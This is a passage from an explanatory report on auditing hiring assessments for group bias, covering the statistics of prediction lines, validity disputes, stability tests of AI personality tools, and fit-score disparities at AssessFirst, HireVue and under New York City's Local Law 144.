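If the slopes differ, the direction of the bias can depend on the score. If the women's line were 2.2 + 0.02 × score, the lines would cross at a score of 60. Women who scored 40 would outperform men with the same score (3.0 against 2.6), while at 80 the men would do better (4.2 against 3.8). An auditor who looked only at the average difference between the lines could miss this.

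The check's greatest weakness is that it assumes the performance measure is unbiased. Suppose managers rate every woman 0.4 points lower than she deserves. The women's line drops to 1.0 + 0.04 × score, the same as the men's, and the test passes the check even though it still underestimates women's job performance. Biased ratings can also make a fair test fail. The auditor can look for a less subjective measure, such as sales figures, but these can be biased too if managers gave men better sales territories.

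Measurement error in the test can create a false difference between two groups' prediction lines. Suppose performance depends on true ability in the same way in both groups, rising 0.04 rating points per point of ability, and the groups' average abilities are 60 and 50. If random error makes up a fifth of the variation in scores within each group, the slope for observed scores falls to 0.032. Each group's line still passes through that group's average score and rating, so at a score of 55 the predicted ratings are 3.24 for the higher-scoring group and 3.16 for the other. A single line for everyone would then seem to overpredict the lower-scoring group's performance.

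Most older studies found that tests slightly overpredicted how well Black students would do, as Aguinis and Culpepper recount. In 2010 Aguinis and two co-authors challenged that conclusion with a very large simulation, which showed that Cleary's method tends to miss differences in slope and often indicates overprediction for minority groups where there may be none. Later researchers again found overprediction for Black students in data from the College Board. When Aguinis and colleagues reanalysed these data, they found that the kind of bias varied between colleges.

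The evidence on Hispanic job applicants is no more settled. A 2020 meta-analysis of 305 samples by Berry and colleagues concluded that cognitive tests would often underpredict their job performance. A 2023 analysis of 119 validation studies, co-written by Berry, found overprediction, depending on which statistical corrections the researchers applied. To settle the question for its own test, a vendor would need scores and performance data from the jobs in question, because citing this literature isn't enough.

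### Typical gaps, and what it costs to avoid them

Employers can choose between selection methods with very different score gaps. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compiles the average score gap between Black and White people for each method and the method's validity, here the correlation between scores and job performance. A correlation of 0 means that the scores are useless for predicting performance, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. The pass-rate columns use the earlier formula to convert d into an impact ratio.

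| Method | d (White minus Black) | Black ÷ White pass rate, if 50% of White applicants pass | Same, if 10% pass | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Structured interviews | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Integrity tests | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
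| Conscientiousness scales | −0.07 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate much the same questions and scores the answers consistently. The other four main personality traits have gaps of 0.03 (agreeableness) to 0.16 (extraversion), but they also predict performance poorly, with validities of 0.10 or less. Some of the gaps come from current employees instead of applicants, which probably makes the gap for job knowledge tests look smaller. Sackett and colleagues leave out other groups because detailed figures don't exist for many of the methods.

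Under the 1998 estimates, employers who cared about both performance and diversity faced a hard choice, because cognitive tests were among the best predictors of job performance but also had the largest score gap between demographic groups. The revised estimates weaken the case for using these tests. Most of the change comes from a dispute over a statistical correction.

Researchers can usually measure performance only among people who got the job. If an employer hires only high scorers, the employees' scores are bunched together, and the correlation with performance is lower among them than it would be among all applicants. This is called range restriction. To correct for it, researchers use U, the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores:

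corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

According to Sackett and colleagues, if an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the applicants' scores are 1.67 times as spread out as those of the people hired (U = 1.67). Correcting for this would raise a correlation of 0.31 to 0.48. But in about 80% of the studies behind these meta-analyses, researchers tested current employees, who had almost certainly been hired some other way, such as by interview. Sackett and colleagues calculated that such hiring usually narrows the spread of test scores by 10% or less, and correcting for that would raise 0.31 only to about 0.34. Earlier researchers had applied the large correction to these studies too. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they lacked the data for a sound one.

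In a 2023 follow-up, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much validity an employer would lose by dropping the cognitive test from a combination of six methods. Validity fell from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones. In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues also concluded that leaving out cognitive tests generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces adverse impact. But they found that employers would still have to give up some validity to reach an impact ratio of 0.80.

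Several psychologists rejected the revision. In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) objected that Sackett and colleagues had assumed, without checking, that range restriction was small among current employees. About 88% of the cognitive test studies used one US government test battery, and its manual reports the spread of scores in each sample. Ones and Viswesvaran argue that these figures show considerable restriction, whatever caused it, and that employers should keep using the higher estimates. Replying to similar criticism, Sackett and colleagues accept that restriction among current employees can matter, but say this requires very selective hiring and a correlation above 0.70 between the test and the original hiring method. They consider that implausible for the average study.

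In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett describes most of the published responses as suggestions for extending the work, and a smaller group as critical. Among the critics, Kulikowski called the revision premature and thought it involved too many subjective decisions (*It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*). Cucina and Hayes argued that a lower validity leads to several paradoxes (*Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*). These three wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025) with Ones, Viswesvaran and another critic.

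*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) puts the validity of cognitive tests in 21st-century studies even lower, at 0.22. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Ones and Viswesvaran had already criticised a conference version for not correcting its 82 studies of current employees for range restriction.

The two sides disagree about how much predictive accuracy an employer would lose by dropping a cognitive test, but neither answer changes the gap of 0.79. If the critics are right, the loss is larger than Sackett and colleagues estimate. An employer who may have to show that a test is job-related can't rely on either side's average, because validity varies so much between settings. For structured interviews, the average is 0.42, but the middle 80% of estimates run from 0.18 to 0.66.

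### Does the test give the same answer twice?

All of this assumes that a candidate who takes the test again would get roughly the same score. Psychologists call this reliability and usually measure it as the correlation between two sets of scores for the same people. A commonly cited minimum for comparing groups is 0.80. For decisions about individuals, a standard textbook recommends at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

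Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. A bathroom scale that is always 5 kg out is perfectly reliable but inaccurate. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with job performance can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.25 limits that correlation to 0.5.

Low reliability can also make a test look fairer than it is. Random error widens the spread of scores without changing the groups' averages, so the observed d equals the true d multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If the true gap is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.36, the observed gap is only 0.3. Random scores would show almost no gap between large groups and would easily pass the four-fifths rule. A small d is therefore reassuring only if the test is also reliable.

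Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, tested the reliability of two products, Humantic AI and Crystal. Both inferred candidates' personalities from CVs or LinkedIn profiles, without asking them any questions. The companies advertised accuracy of 80% or more without explaining how they measured it. Both products gave scores on DiSC, a four-trait personality scheme whose own website advises against using it to screen job applicants.

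The researchers bought ordinary subscriptions and collected documents from 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University. Between November 2020 and September 2021 they ran the documents through the products, changing one thing at a time as far as they could, and compared the scores. They required a correlation of at least 0.90 for every trait. They also checked whether a change moved everyone's scores up or down, since a correlation wouldn't show that. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across traits.

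| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the same CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 or higher |
| Same CV, scored a month later | identical scores | 0.96 or higher |
| LinkedIn link added to the CV | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of CV | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

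For two people, Crystal's steadiness score doubled from about 30 to about 60 when the CV was a PDF instead of plain text, and for two others it roughly halved. The low correlations between scores from CVs and scores from LinkedIn profiles are more damaging, because both products let employers rank candidates who supplied a CV alongside candidates who supplied a LinkedIn profile. Humantic AI's correlation is based on only the 27 people whose CVs didn't mention LinkedIn. The results for profiles scored months apart are the hardest to interpret, since people may have updated their profiles in the meantime.

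Some of the instability arose because Humantic AI permanently linked an email address to a LinkedIn profile if a CV contained both. From then on, it gave the same personality profile to any document with that email address. The researchers could also change a LinkedIn profile's score by submitting a linked CV containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. Their evidence supports that for the uses they tested, because a tool that ranks people differently depending on which document they send can't be measuring a stable trait well. But they didn't test whether the scores predicted job performance or whether the products discriminated. They did break some results down by group. In one comparison of Crystal's scores over time, the correlation among the 53 men was only 0.23, but the sample was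 too small and too uniform for broad conclusions. They also left out the "job fit" and "match" scores because they didn't know how employers defined an ideal candidate or where employers set cut-offs.

The results describe the two products as they worked in 2020 and 2021, and either company may have changed its models since. Rhea and colleagues released their software and anonymised data, so other auditors can repeat the comparisons on newer versions. SIOP (2024) published five minimum criteria for AI-based hiring assessments, including that all steps and decisions in developing and scoring an assessment should be documented for auditors to check.

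## Why can a clean report on the questionnaires say little about the recommendation?

An employer who sorts candidates by fit relies on the kind of "job fit" and "match" scores that Rhea and colleagues did not test. For mostly arithmetic reasons, a fit score can differ a lot between groups even when every trait score used to calculate it differs only slightly.

### How small gaps add up

Suppose a vendor measures ten traits that are unrelated to each other, and men score slightly higher than women on each one, with a d of 0.25. If the algorithm averages the ten scores for a particular job, the difference between men and women on that average has a d of 0.79.

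Averaging the ten traits leaves the gap between the two groups at a quarter of a standard deviation on the original scales, but it reduces the spread of scores. Few people score high on all ten traits or low on all ten, so each person's high and low scores partly cancel out, and the averages vary much less than scores on any one trait. If the ten traits are unrelated, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√10, or about 0.32, of the original. Measured against that smaller spread, the gap is 0.25 × √10, or about 0.79 standard deviations.

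For scales with the same standard deviation, the general formula for a weighted sum is

d of the sum = Σwᵢdᵢ / √(Σwᵢ² + 2Σwᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of a scale, dᵢ is its gap, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between two scales within each group. The last sum runs over every pair of scales. With k equally weighted scales and an average correlation of r, the formula becomes

d of the sum = Σdᵢ / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

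Sackett and colleagues present this second version in their 2009 chapter on decision aids. If the ten traits correlate at 0.2, the result is 2.5 ÷ √28, or 0.47. The table shows how the result for the ten traits changes with the correlation, with impact ratios calculated from the earlier conversion formula.

| Correlation between the ten traits | d of the total | Impact ratio if 50% of men pass | Impact ratio if 10% of men pass |
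|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all ten measure the same thing) | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

A vendor who tests the ten traits one at a time could truthfully report ten small gaps in every row.

When an employer combines a test with a d of 1.0 and an unrelated measure with no gap, the combined score has a d of 0.71, though Sackett and colleagues report that many of their fellow psychologists would average the two gaps and say 0.5. Adding a third, fourth and fifth measure, also with no gap, reduces the combined d only to 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45. *Adverse Impact and Predictive Efficiency of Various Predictor Combinations* (1997) similarly found that adding low-gap measures to a high-gap ability test made the group difference substantially smaller, but most combinations still failed the four-fifths rule.

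Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose that men score 0.2 higher on assertiveness, women score 0.2 higher on planning, and these two traits of Ana's are unrelated. With equal weights, the total has no gap. With the sales job's weights of 0.8 for assertiveness and 0.2 for planning, the formula gives a d of (0.16 − 0.04) ÷ √0.68 = 0.15 in favour of men. The weights are swapped for the accounts job, which produces the same gap in favour of women. If each employer sets a cutoff that only the top tenth of the favoured group passes, both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of about 0.77 for women in sales and for men in accounts.

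A model can also reward low scores on a trait, which reverses that trait's gap. If the sales job called for high assertiveness and low planning, the two gaps would add up instead of cancelling.

### When a model rewards a range of scores

Some vendors don't add up trait scores. AssessFirst, a French vendor with more than 3,500 client companies, published a study of its product's "accessibility and equity" in 2022. One example in the study is a model for a client that wanted creative people who work well with others. The model's target scores are 7 to 10 out of 10 on "adapts to change" and seven other scales, and 1 to 4 on "controls own feelings".

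*Gender equity in hiring* (Kubiak, Efremova and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version of the scoring used to test AssessFirst's models. On each scale, a candidate gets the maximum if their score fits the model, the minimum if it is at the opposite end, and a middle value if it is neutral. The fit score is the average of these values as a percentage. If the middle value is half the maximum, a candidate who fits a five-scale model on three scales, is neutral on one and is at the opposite end on another gets 3.5 ÷ 5, or 70%.

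Under this rule, a 7 counts the same as a 10, but a candidate who moves from 6 to 7 gains half a scale. A group's result therefore depends on the spread of its scores as well as their average, as it does with a simple cut-off. Suppose two groups both average 5.5 on a scale and their scores follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first group and 1.6 in the second. Then 22.7% of the first group and 17.4% of the second score 7 or more, so the second group's rate is 0.77 times the first's.

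If the model instead rewarded scores from 4 to 7, the advantage would shift to the less varied group, with 65% of its members in that range compared with 55% of the more varied group. Readers can check for this only if the vendor publishes each group's standard deviation. AssessFirst's tables for people with and without a disability give each group's average and d, but not separate standard deviations.

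### Who sets up the model

For each job, someone has to choose the scales, their direction, their weights and the cut-off. Even with only 20 personality scales, where a high score on each can count for the candidate, count against them or be ignored, there are about 3.5 billion possible models, so no vendor can test them all in advance.

The employer makes many of these choices. AssessFirst advertises that clients can adjust more than 50 criteria and create a model in a few minutes. In Test Partnership's *Job Fit Score*, the employer drags the traits it considers most important into a box, and the software averages them. The vendor points out that this leaves the questionnaire unchanged. Predictive Index's *Fit Rating overview* describes a score from 1 to 5 for how closely a candidate's behavioural results match a "job target". The US government's personnel office (OPM) provides a *Weighting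 Worksheet for Combining USA Hire with an AQ*, which has a space for the weight of each assessment and another for the rationale.

An employer can also let an algorithm choose the scales. Kubiak and colleagues studied 208 models that 18 AssessFirst clients had built this way. For each model, the employer picked 20 to 151 current employees in the job, 41 on average. The employees filled in the personality questionnaire, their managers rated their performance from 1 to 5, and a regression selected the scales that best predicted the ratings.

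Twenty employees is a very small sample for choosing among 20 scales. About one scale would look related to performance at the 5% significance level by chance alone, and including it can bring its group gap into the model. Kubiak and colleagues report an average accuracy of 82%. But in AssessFirst's *Guide d'auto-évaluation pour les systèmes d'IA* (2023), a self-assessment based on questions from the French data protection authority, the company answered "not applicable" when asked how it divides data into training and test sets and whether it uses cross-validation. If AssessFirst measured accuracy on the same employees it used to build the models, the 82% is too high. The company also wrote that it does not formally study whether the employees used to build each model are representative.

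### What AssessFirst found in its questionnaires

AssessFirst's 2022 study is unusually useful because it covers both parts of the product and gives enough numbers for an outsider to redo the calculations. It tests three questionnaires. SHAPE measures 20 aspects of personality, DRIVE measures 20 motivations, and BRAIN measures reasoning. The table gives the largest gap for each comparison, ignoring its direction.

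| Groups compared | People | Largest d, personality | Largest d, motivation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 332,587 | 0.28 | 0.28 | averages of 5.74 and 5.59 out of 10 |
| Under 35, and 35 or over | 64,675 | 0.26 | 0.25 | none published |
| With and without a disability | 2,972 with a disability | 0.26 | 0.34 | d of 0.30 |
| White, Black, Asian and other | 1,515 | none published | none published | averages from 5.49 to 5.74 out of 10 |

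AssessFirst concluded that there were no major differences. That is fair by the usual labels, since only two of the 40 personality and motivation scales have a disability gap above 0.3. People with a disability scored lower on "excelling every day" (0.31) and higher on "maintaining personal balance" (0.34).

The labels in the disability tables are less consistent. AssessFirst calls a gap of 0.17 on one motivation scale "very small" but marks a gap of 0.28 on the eighth scale with a dash, meaning no effect. *Psychometric properties* (2023), a later AssessFirst technical guide, lists the eighth scale as "having influence". That scale matters for one of the three jobs.

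AssessFirst suggests that education may explain the disability gaps, because more of the people without a disability had a master's degree or doctorate. It found similar effects on several of the same scales when it compared people by degree. This explanation may well be right, but it doesn't change the pass rates, because the algorithm scores answers the same way whatever caused them.

### The same people under three job models

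For the second part of the study, three psychologists at AssessFirst turned one client's job descriptions into models for a project manager, a customer adviser and a qualified technician. The software recommends anyone with a fit score of 60% or more, labels scores of 40% to 59% a "zone of uncertainty", and rates anyone below 40% as having a low potential for success.

AssessFirst ran all three models on the same 27,958 people, 2,229 of whom had a disability, so the comparison is close to an experiment in which only the model changes. The recommendation rates and ratios here come from the study's counts. A positive d means that people without a disability had higher fit scores.

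| Model | Recommended, with a disability | Recommended, without | Rate with ÷ rate without | d of the fit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | 179 of 2,229 (8.0%) | 3,150 of 25,729 (12.2%) | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Customer adviser | 568 of 2,229 (25.5%) | 5,707 of 25,729 (22.2%) | 1.15 | −0.05 |
| Qualified technician | 363 of 2,229 (16.3%) | 3,495 of 25,729 (13.6%) | 1.20 | −0.11 |

If the project manager model had recommended people with a disability at the same rate as everyone else, it would have recommended about 273 of them instead of 179. The gap is 5.9 times the typical chance variation in the z-test. The other two models recommended people with a disability slightly more often than everyone else, which is also unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 3.6 for both).

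The scales in each model explain most of this. The project manager model rewards being assertive, excelling every day, analysing data and having influence, and people with a disability averaged lower on all four. It also rewards "devoting themselves to their career", which appears to be the opposite end of the personal balance scale, where the gap was largest. Of this model's scales with a clear gap, only "having autonomy" helped them. The technician model also rewards autonomy, along with not seeking to lead others and liking clearly defined tasks and a disciplined environment. All of these preferences favour people with a disability, on average.

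An employer with both the questionnaire gaps and the list of scales could have roughly predicted the three results. Eleven of the project manager model's 19 scales can be matched by name and position to gaps in the questionnaire tables, as can 8 of the adviser's 13 and 8 of the technician's 16. If the remaining scales have no gap, all scales count equally, and none are correlated, the formula for a sum gives a d of 0.29 for the project manager, −0.01 for the adviser and −0.10 for the technician. The actual values were 0.28, −0.05 and −0.11.

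The close agreement is partly luck, because the assumptions are crude and AssessFirst's models give credit for scores within certain ranges. Still, nobody could make the estimate from the questionnaire tables alone.

### How a comparison of the pool hides the gap

AssessFirst judged all three models equitable for people with a disability. It counted a model as equitable if this group made up about the same share of the people recommended as of the people assessed. For the project manager model, people with a disability were 8% of those assessed and 5% of those recommended, which AssessFirst called "very similar" proportions.

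People with disabilities make up 8% of the pool, so their share could fall by at most eight points, even if the model rejected all of them. The drop from 8% to 5% is therefore larger than it looks. The smaller the group, the smaller the change that represents a serious gap. The table shows how a group's share changes when its impact ratio is exactly 0.8.

| Share of the pool | Share of those recommended |
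|---|---|
| 50% | 44.4% |
| 8% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 1.6% |

For a group of 8%, a change of 1.5 points is enough to reach the four-fifths threshold. AssessFirst didn't say how large a change would have counted as a problem.

A reader can recover the ratio of the two selection rates from the two shares. If a group makes up a share p of the pool and q of the people recommended, its selection rate divided by everyone else's is

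[q ÷ (1 − q)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)]

This gives 0.66 with the unrounded shares of 7.97% and 5.38%, but 0.61 with the rounded 8% and 5%. If a vendor reports only whole percentages for a small group, the result could therefore be far off.

AssessFirst's second argument was that the average fit scores were "almost similar", at 48.35 for people with a disability and 50.54 for people without, a d of 0.28. But the cut-off of 60 is well above both averages, and AssessFirst's own table of fit bands shows the ratio falling as the cut-off rises:

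| Fit score needed for a project manager | With a disability | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | 84.6% | 90.7% | 0.93 |
| 50% or more | 43.6% | 55.0% | 0.79 |
| 60% or more | 8.0% | 12.2% | 0.66 |

The model gave 15.4% of people with a disability a fit score below 40%, the lowest band, compared with 9.3% of everyone else. People with a disability made up about an eighth of that band.

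The age results have a similar problem. AssessFirst compared each of four age groups with all the others combined, and the largest d was 0.10 for the project manager and 0.15 for the adviser. But the project manager model recommended 9.7% of people aged 18 to 25 and 12.8% of those aged 46 and over, a ratio of 0.76. For the adviser, the ratio between people aged 26 to 35 and the oldest group was 0.79. Both models favoured older people, who are more often the focus of concern about age discrimination in hiring.

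The models did better on gender. Among 374,841 people, the impact ratio for men was 0.95 for the project manager, 0.87 for the adviser and 0.83 for the technician. AssessFirst then tried to show that a model stays fair even if it is based only on male employees. It analysed the profiles of 169,864 men, built a model from the traits that were slightly more prominent among them, and found that the model recommended 39% of men and 36% of women.

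That is a ratio of 0.90, which is somewhat reassuring. But the test sample also has exactly 169,864 men, so they appear to be the same men. The experiment also used no performance ratings or past hiring decisions. AssessFirst offered it as an answer to Amazon's CV-screening algorithm, which learned from a decade of mostly male hires to mark women down. But a model that learns only what men are typically like can't pick up a manager's bias against women, because nobody in the data has judged any women.

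### What the ratio of 0.66 can and cannot establish

The project manager result doesn't prove that AssessFirst or its client discriminated against anyone. The people in the sample were general users of the platform, including job seekers and students, and most had probably never applied to be a project manager. People who apply for a job tend to match its profile better than the general public does. When AssessFirst repeated the gender and age comparisons on people who had registered as project managers, the gaps between age groups nearly disappeared. It could not repeat the disability comparison because too few people in this group had reported a disability.

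"Disability" is also a very broad category. It includes 464 people with dyslexia, 303 with a physical disability, 279 with a hearing impairment and 55 with autism, and more than a third of the 2,972 people in the questionnaire sample fall under "other". A model could treat one of these groups much worse than average and another much better. AssessFirst combined them because the separate samples were small, which is sensible. But AssessFirst states on a web page summarising the research, *Study of accessibility and equity*, that its results are "blind" to disability and "a range of neurodiverse conditions". The published tables don't give separate results for any such condition.

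The four-fifths rule doesn't bind a French vendor, and it wasn't designed for disability, where the question is often whether a particular person could do the job with some adjustment. Still, a ratio of 0.66 in a sample this large is a good reason to look further. The next step would be to test whether assertiveness and devotion to one's career predict how well people manage projects at this client, but the study has no data on that. The psychologists worked from a job description, and AssessFirst doesn't report how any of the people recommended went on to perform.

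The study also leaves out ethnicity when it tests the algorithm. AssessFirst says that French law prevents it from collecting such data in many countries, and that it will run the analysis when it has enough people. The sample it used for the questionnaires, with 901 White and 168 Black users, would have been too small, because even a gap as large as the one for disability would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time.

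### Later studies and a changing product

The following year, Kubiak and colleagues tested the 208 client-built models on 273,293 platform users, but only for gender differences. Two of the four authors worked at AssessFirst. Women's fit scores averaged 52.97 and men's 53.22, a d of about 0.02. The average impact ratio was 0.91 when they compared women's rate with men's and 0.90 for the reverse.

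Individual models varied around these averages, and the lowest ratio for women was 0.74. This is because, as Kubiak and colleagues acknowledge, combining several traits can enlarge or offset a gender difference. They also used a looser cut-off than the 2022 study, counting anyone with a fit score above 60% or in the top 30% for a given model as recommended. The 2022 project manager model recommended only 11% of men and women. If fit scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.28 gives an impact ratio of about 0.61 when 12% of the higher-scoring group pass, and about 0.70 when 30% do. Some of the 208 models would therefore probably have lower impact ratios at an employer that interviews only the top tenth.

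In its 2023 self-assessment, AssessFirst wrote that no independent third party had yet tested the algorithm. It has since announced an outside audit. According to its undated web page *Equity by Design*, the auditing firm Holistic AI certified the product "bias-free" on gender, ethnicity and the combination of the two, a list that doesn't include disability.

AssessFirst has since developed a new personality questionnaire, SWIPE (2023), with 18 scales in place of SHAPE's 20. The November 2023 technical guide has a fairness section for each of the three questionnaires, but its table of contents doesn't list one for the fit algorithm.

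Employers also have new ways to build a model. AssessFirst's *How to set up a predictive model?*, a help page with screenshots from February 2026, says that a client can have AI generate a model from a pasted job advert, and that the software will warn of discriminating criteria in the advert. Models can now include reasoning as well as personality and motivation. A client can also switch off questionnaires for a particular job, and the page's example keeps only DRIVE, the questionnaire with the largest disability gaps in 2022.

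## What do published bias audits test, and what do they leave out?

Outside audits, such as the one AssessFirst has announced, can also miss parts of a product. In 2020, the auditing firm ORCAA closely examined how one type of HireVue assessment worked but published almost no numbers. The audits that New York City has required since 2023 consist mostly of numbers, and readers often can't tell which employers, jobs or applicants the numbers describe.

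### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's pre-built assessments for students and others starting their careers. Candidates recorded answers to interview questions by webcam and played psychometric games. Algorithms turned these into scores for eight competencies, such as communication, adaptability and cognitive ability. In the case ORCAA examined, an employer ranked candidates by score, invited those at the top to an in-person interview, rejected those at the bottom, and had a person review the rest.

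ORCAA encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case that would raise hard questions about fairness. It then asked HireVue's own teams, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the algorithm could fail and what that would mean for them. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

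The audit did not cover custom assessments, which HireVue designed to predict an outcome the client chose, such as sales or performance reviews. A manager's past bias can most easily reach the algorithm in these assessments. For the pre-built ones, ORCAA checked validity by testing whether the models accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would give, or that candidates would get on psychometric tests, and found that they did. But if the reviewers had marked people down for their accents, an accurate model would have done the same. The check also gives no evidence about job performance.

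HireVue's rule for releasing an assessment combined several of the measures described earlier. For sex, age, race and ethnicity, HireVue calculated an impact ratio for the group with the lowest pass rate. If the ratio was above 0.8, with at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall, it found no evidence of a practically significant gap. If the ratio was below 0.8, it usually found such evidence. But it called the result inconclusive if the sample was small, or if the ratio was only slightly below 0.8 while the odds ratio was between 0.7 and 1.4 and Cohen's h was below 0.2.

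HireVue also ran a z-test, and it withheld an assessment only if the gap was both practically and statistically significant. When the evidence was partial or inconclusive, it recommended that clients not use the assessment to disqualify anyone, and it worked to reduce the gap or collect more data.

Requiring both kinds of evidence prevents many false alarms but also means missing some real gaps. Suppose 350 men and 50 women take an assessment that would, in the long run, pass 50% of men and 35% of women. That sample meets HireVue's minimum, but the z-test would find a significant gap only about half the time.

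The exception for ratios slightly below 0.8 is also easy to meet when few people pass. If 10% of men and 7.8% of women pass, the impact ratio is 0.78, the odds ratio is 0.76, and h is only 0.08. HireVue could call this result inconclusive even with 10,000 people of each sex, even though chance would almost never produce such a gap in groups that large.

In the case that ORCAA examined, the four-fifths test was at the lower of two cut-offs, which separated candidates whom the employer would disqualify from those who could proceed. A tool can pass the test at this cut-off and fail it at the upper one, as the earlier table of impact ratios shows. When choosing between models, HireVue also looked at d and at whether a model tended to rank one group above another, which could reveal a gap among the top scorers. ORCAA published no results for any of these measures.

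The audit did find a problem that pass rates alone might not have revealed. HireVue's software sent about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they seemed to contain too little to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a reviewer. But these candidates may have had a better chance with a human reviewer than with the algorithm. ORCAA would have needed pass rates from before and after the change to find out.

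The document's tables list 20 steps to improve fairness. Six were in place or under way before the audit, HireVue had completed four since, and the other ten were in progress or planned. ORCAA took HireVue's word for the status of these steps without checking it. Brookings pointed out that ORCAA had not independently analysed HireVue's data either. The audit is therefore better evidence of which problems people had thought of than of how well HireVue had solved them.

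### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's law, by contrast, requires an auditor to calculate and disclose certain figures, but not to interview anyone or inspect a model. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores candidates, the auditor uses scoring rates instead of selection rates. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. Either way, the auditor compares men with women, seven racial and ethnic groups with each other, and the 14 combinations of sex and race. A full audit of one tool therefore has 23 impact ratios. The required comparisons don't cover age or disability.

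These calculations use the tool's output, such as a fit score or a recommendation. A city audit can therefore cover the recommendation step, which a vendor's technical report on its questionnaires may omit. But the rules don't require auditors to test whether the questions work the same way in each group or whether the scores predict job performance.

If an auditor uses the exemption for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, the summary must explain why and still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. It must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer has to post the summary on the jobs section of its website before using the tool, and can't use a tool whose latest audit is more than a year old.

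The audits have no pass mark. Employers don't have to act on the results, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions. An employer whose audit finds an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although using it may break other laws against discrimination.

The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But DCWP doesn't approve auditors, and a vendor can arrange an audit of its own tool for its clients to use.

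### Why the median can hide a gap

In 2023 and 2024, the auditing firm BABL AI audited the matching model of Eightfold, a vendor that scores how well applicants match a job. For a match score, the auditor has to find the median among all applicants and count how many people in each group score above it, regardless of the score an employer requires for an interview.

The impact ratio is usually lower at a high cut-off. If equal numbers of men and women apply and d is 0.25, the ratio is 0.82 when the cut-off is the median but 0.63 when it is a score that only 10% of the men reach. The published audit would include only the 0.82 figure.

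On a coarse scale, the median may not divide the applicants in half. If the median match score is 3 out of 5 and 40% of applicants score exactly 3, perhaps only 30% score above it. The auditor is then testing a stricter cut-off than an even split, and how strict it is depends on how the vendor rounds its scores.

In DCWP's worked example, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The share scoring above the median is 54.3% for men and 44.7% for women, an impact ratio of 0.82. But ten of the 14 combinations of sex and race have a ratio below 0.8. Asian women have the lowest, 0.33, with three of 12 scoring above the median. No combined group has more than 20 people, so chance could explain many of these gaps. The rules don't require a significance test or confidence interval to help readers judge whether it does.

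### Mixing employers and jobs

An audit can combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hired for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on such an audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool.

Combining results across jobs can make gaps disappear. In the earlier example of Ana's two applications, one algorithm favoured men for sales jobs and another favoured women for accounts jobs, with an impact ratio of about 0.77 in each case. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for each job. 100 men and 77 women pass for sales, and 77 men and 100 women pass for accounts. If the auditor treats the two algorithms as one tool and adds up the results, 177 of 2,000 men and 177 of 2,000 women pass, and the impact ratio is exactly 1.

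Pooling data from several employers can also hide a disparity at a small one. Suppose a small firm passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60. If the other employers in the audit pass 5,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women, the combined ratio is above 0.99. The small firm can post that combined figure on its website because it supplied its data.

Pooling data across employers is useful because a firm that has never used a tool has no results to audit, and one that hires 30 people a year may never have enough. An auditor who pools data could still publish the range of results across employers and jobs alongside the total.

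### What 116 audits reported

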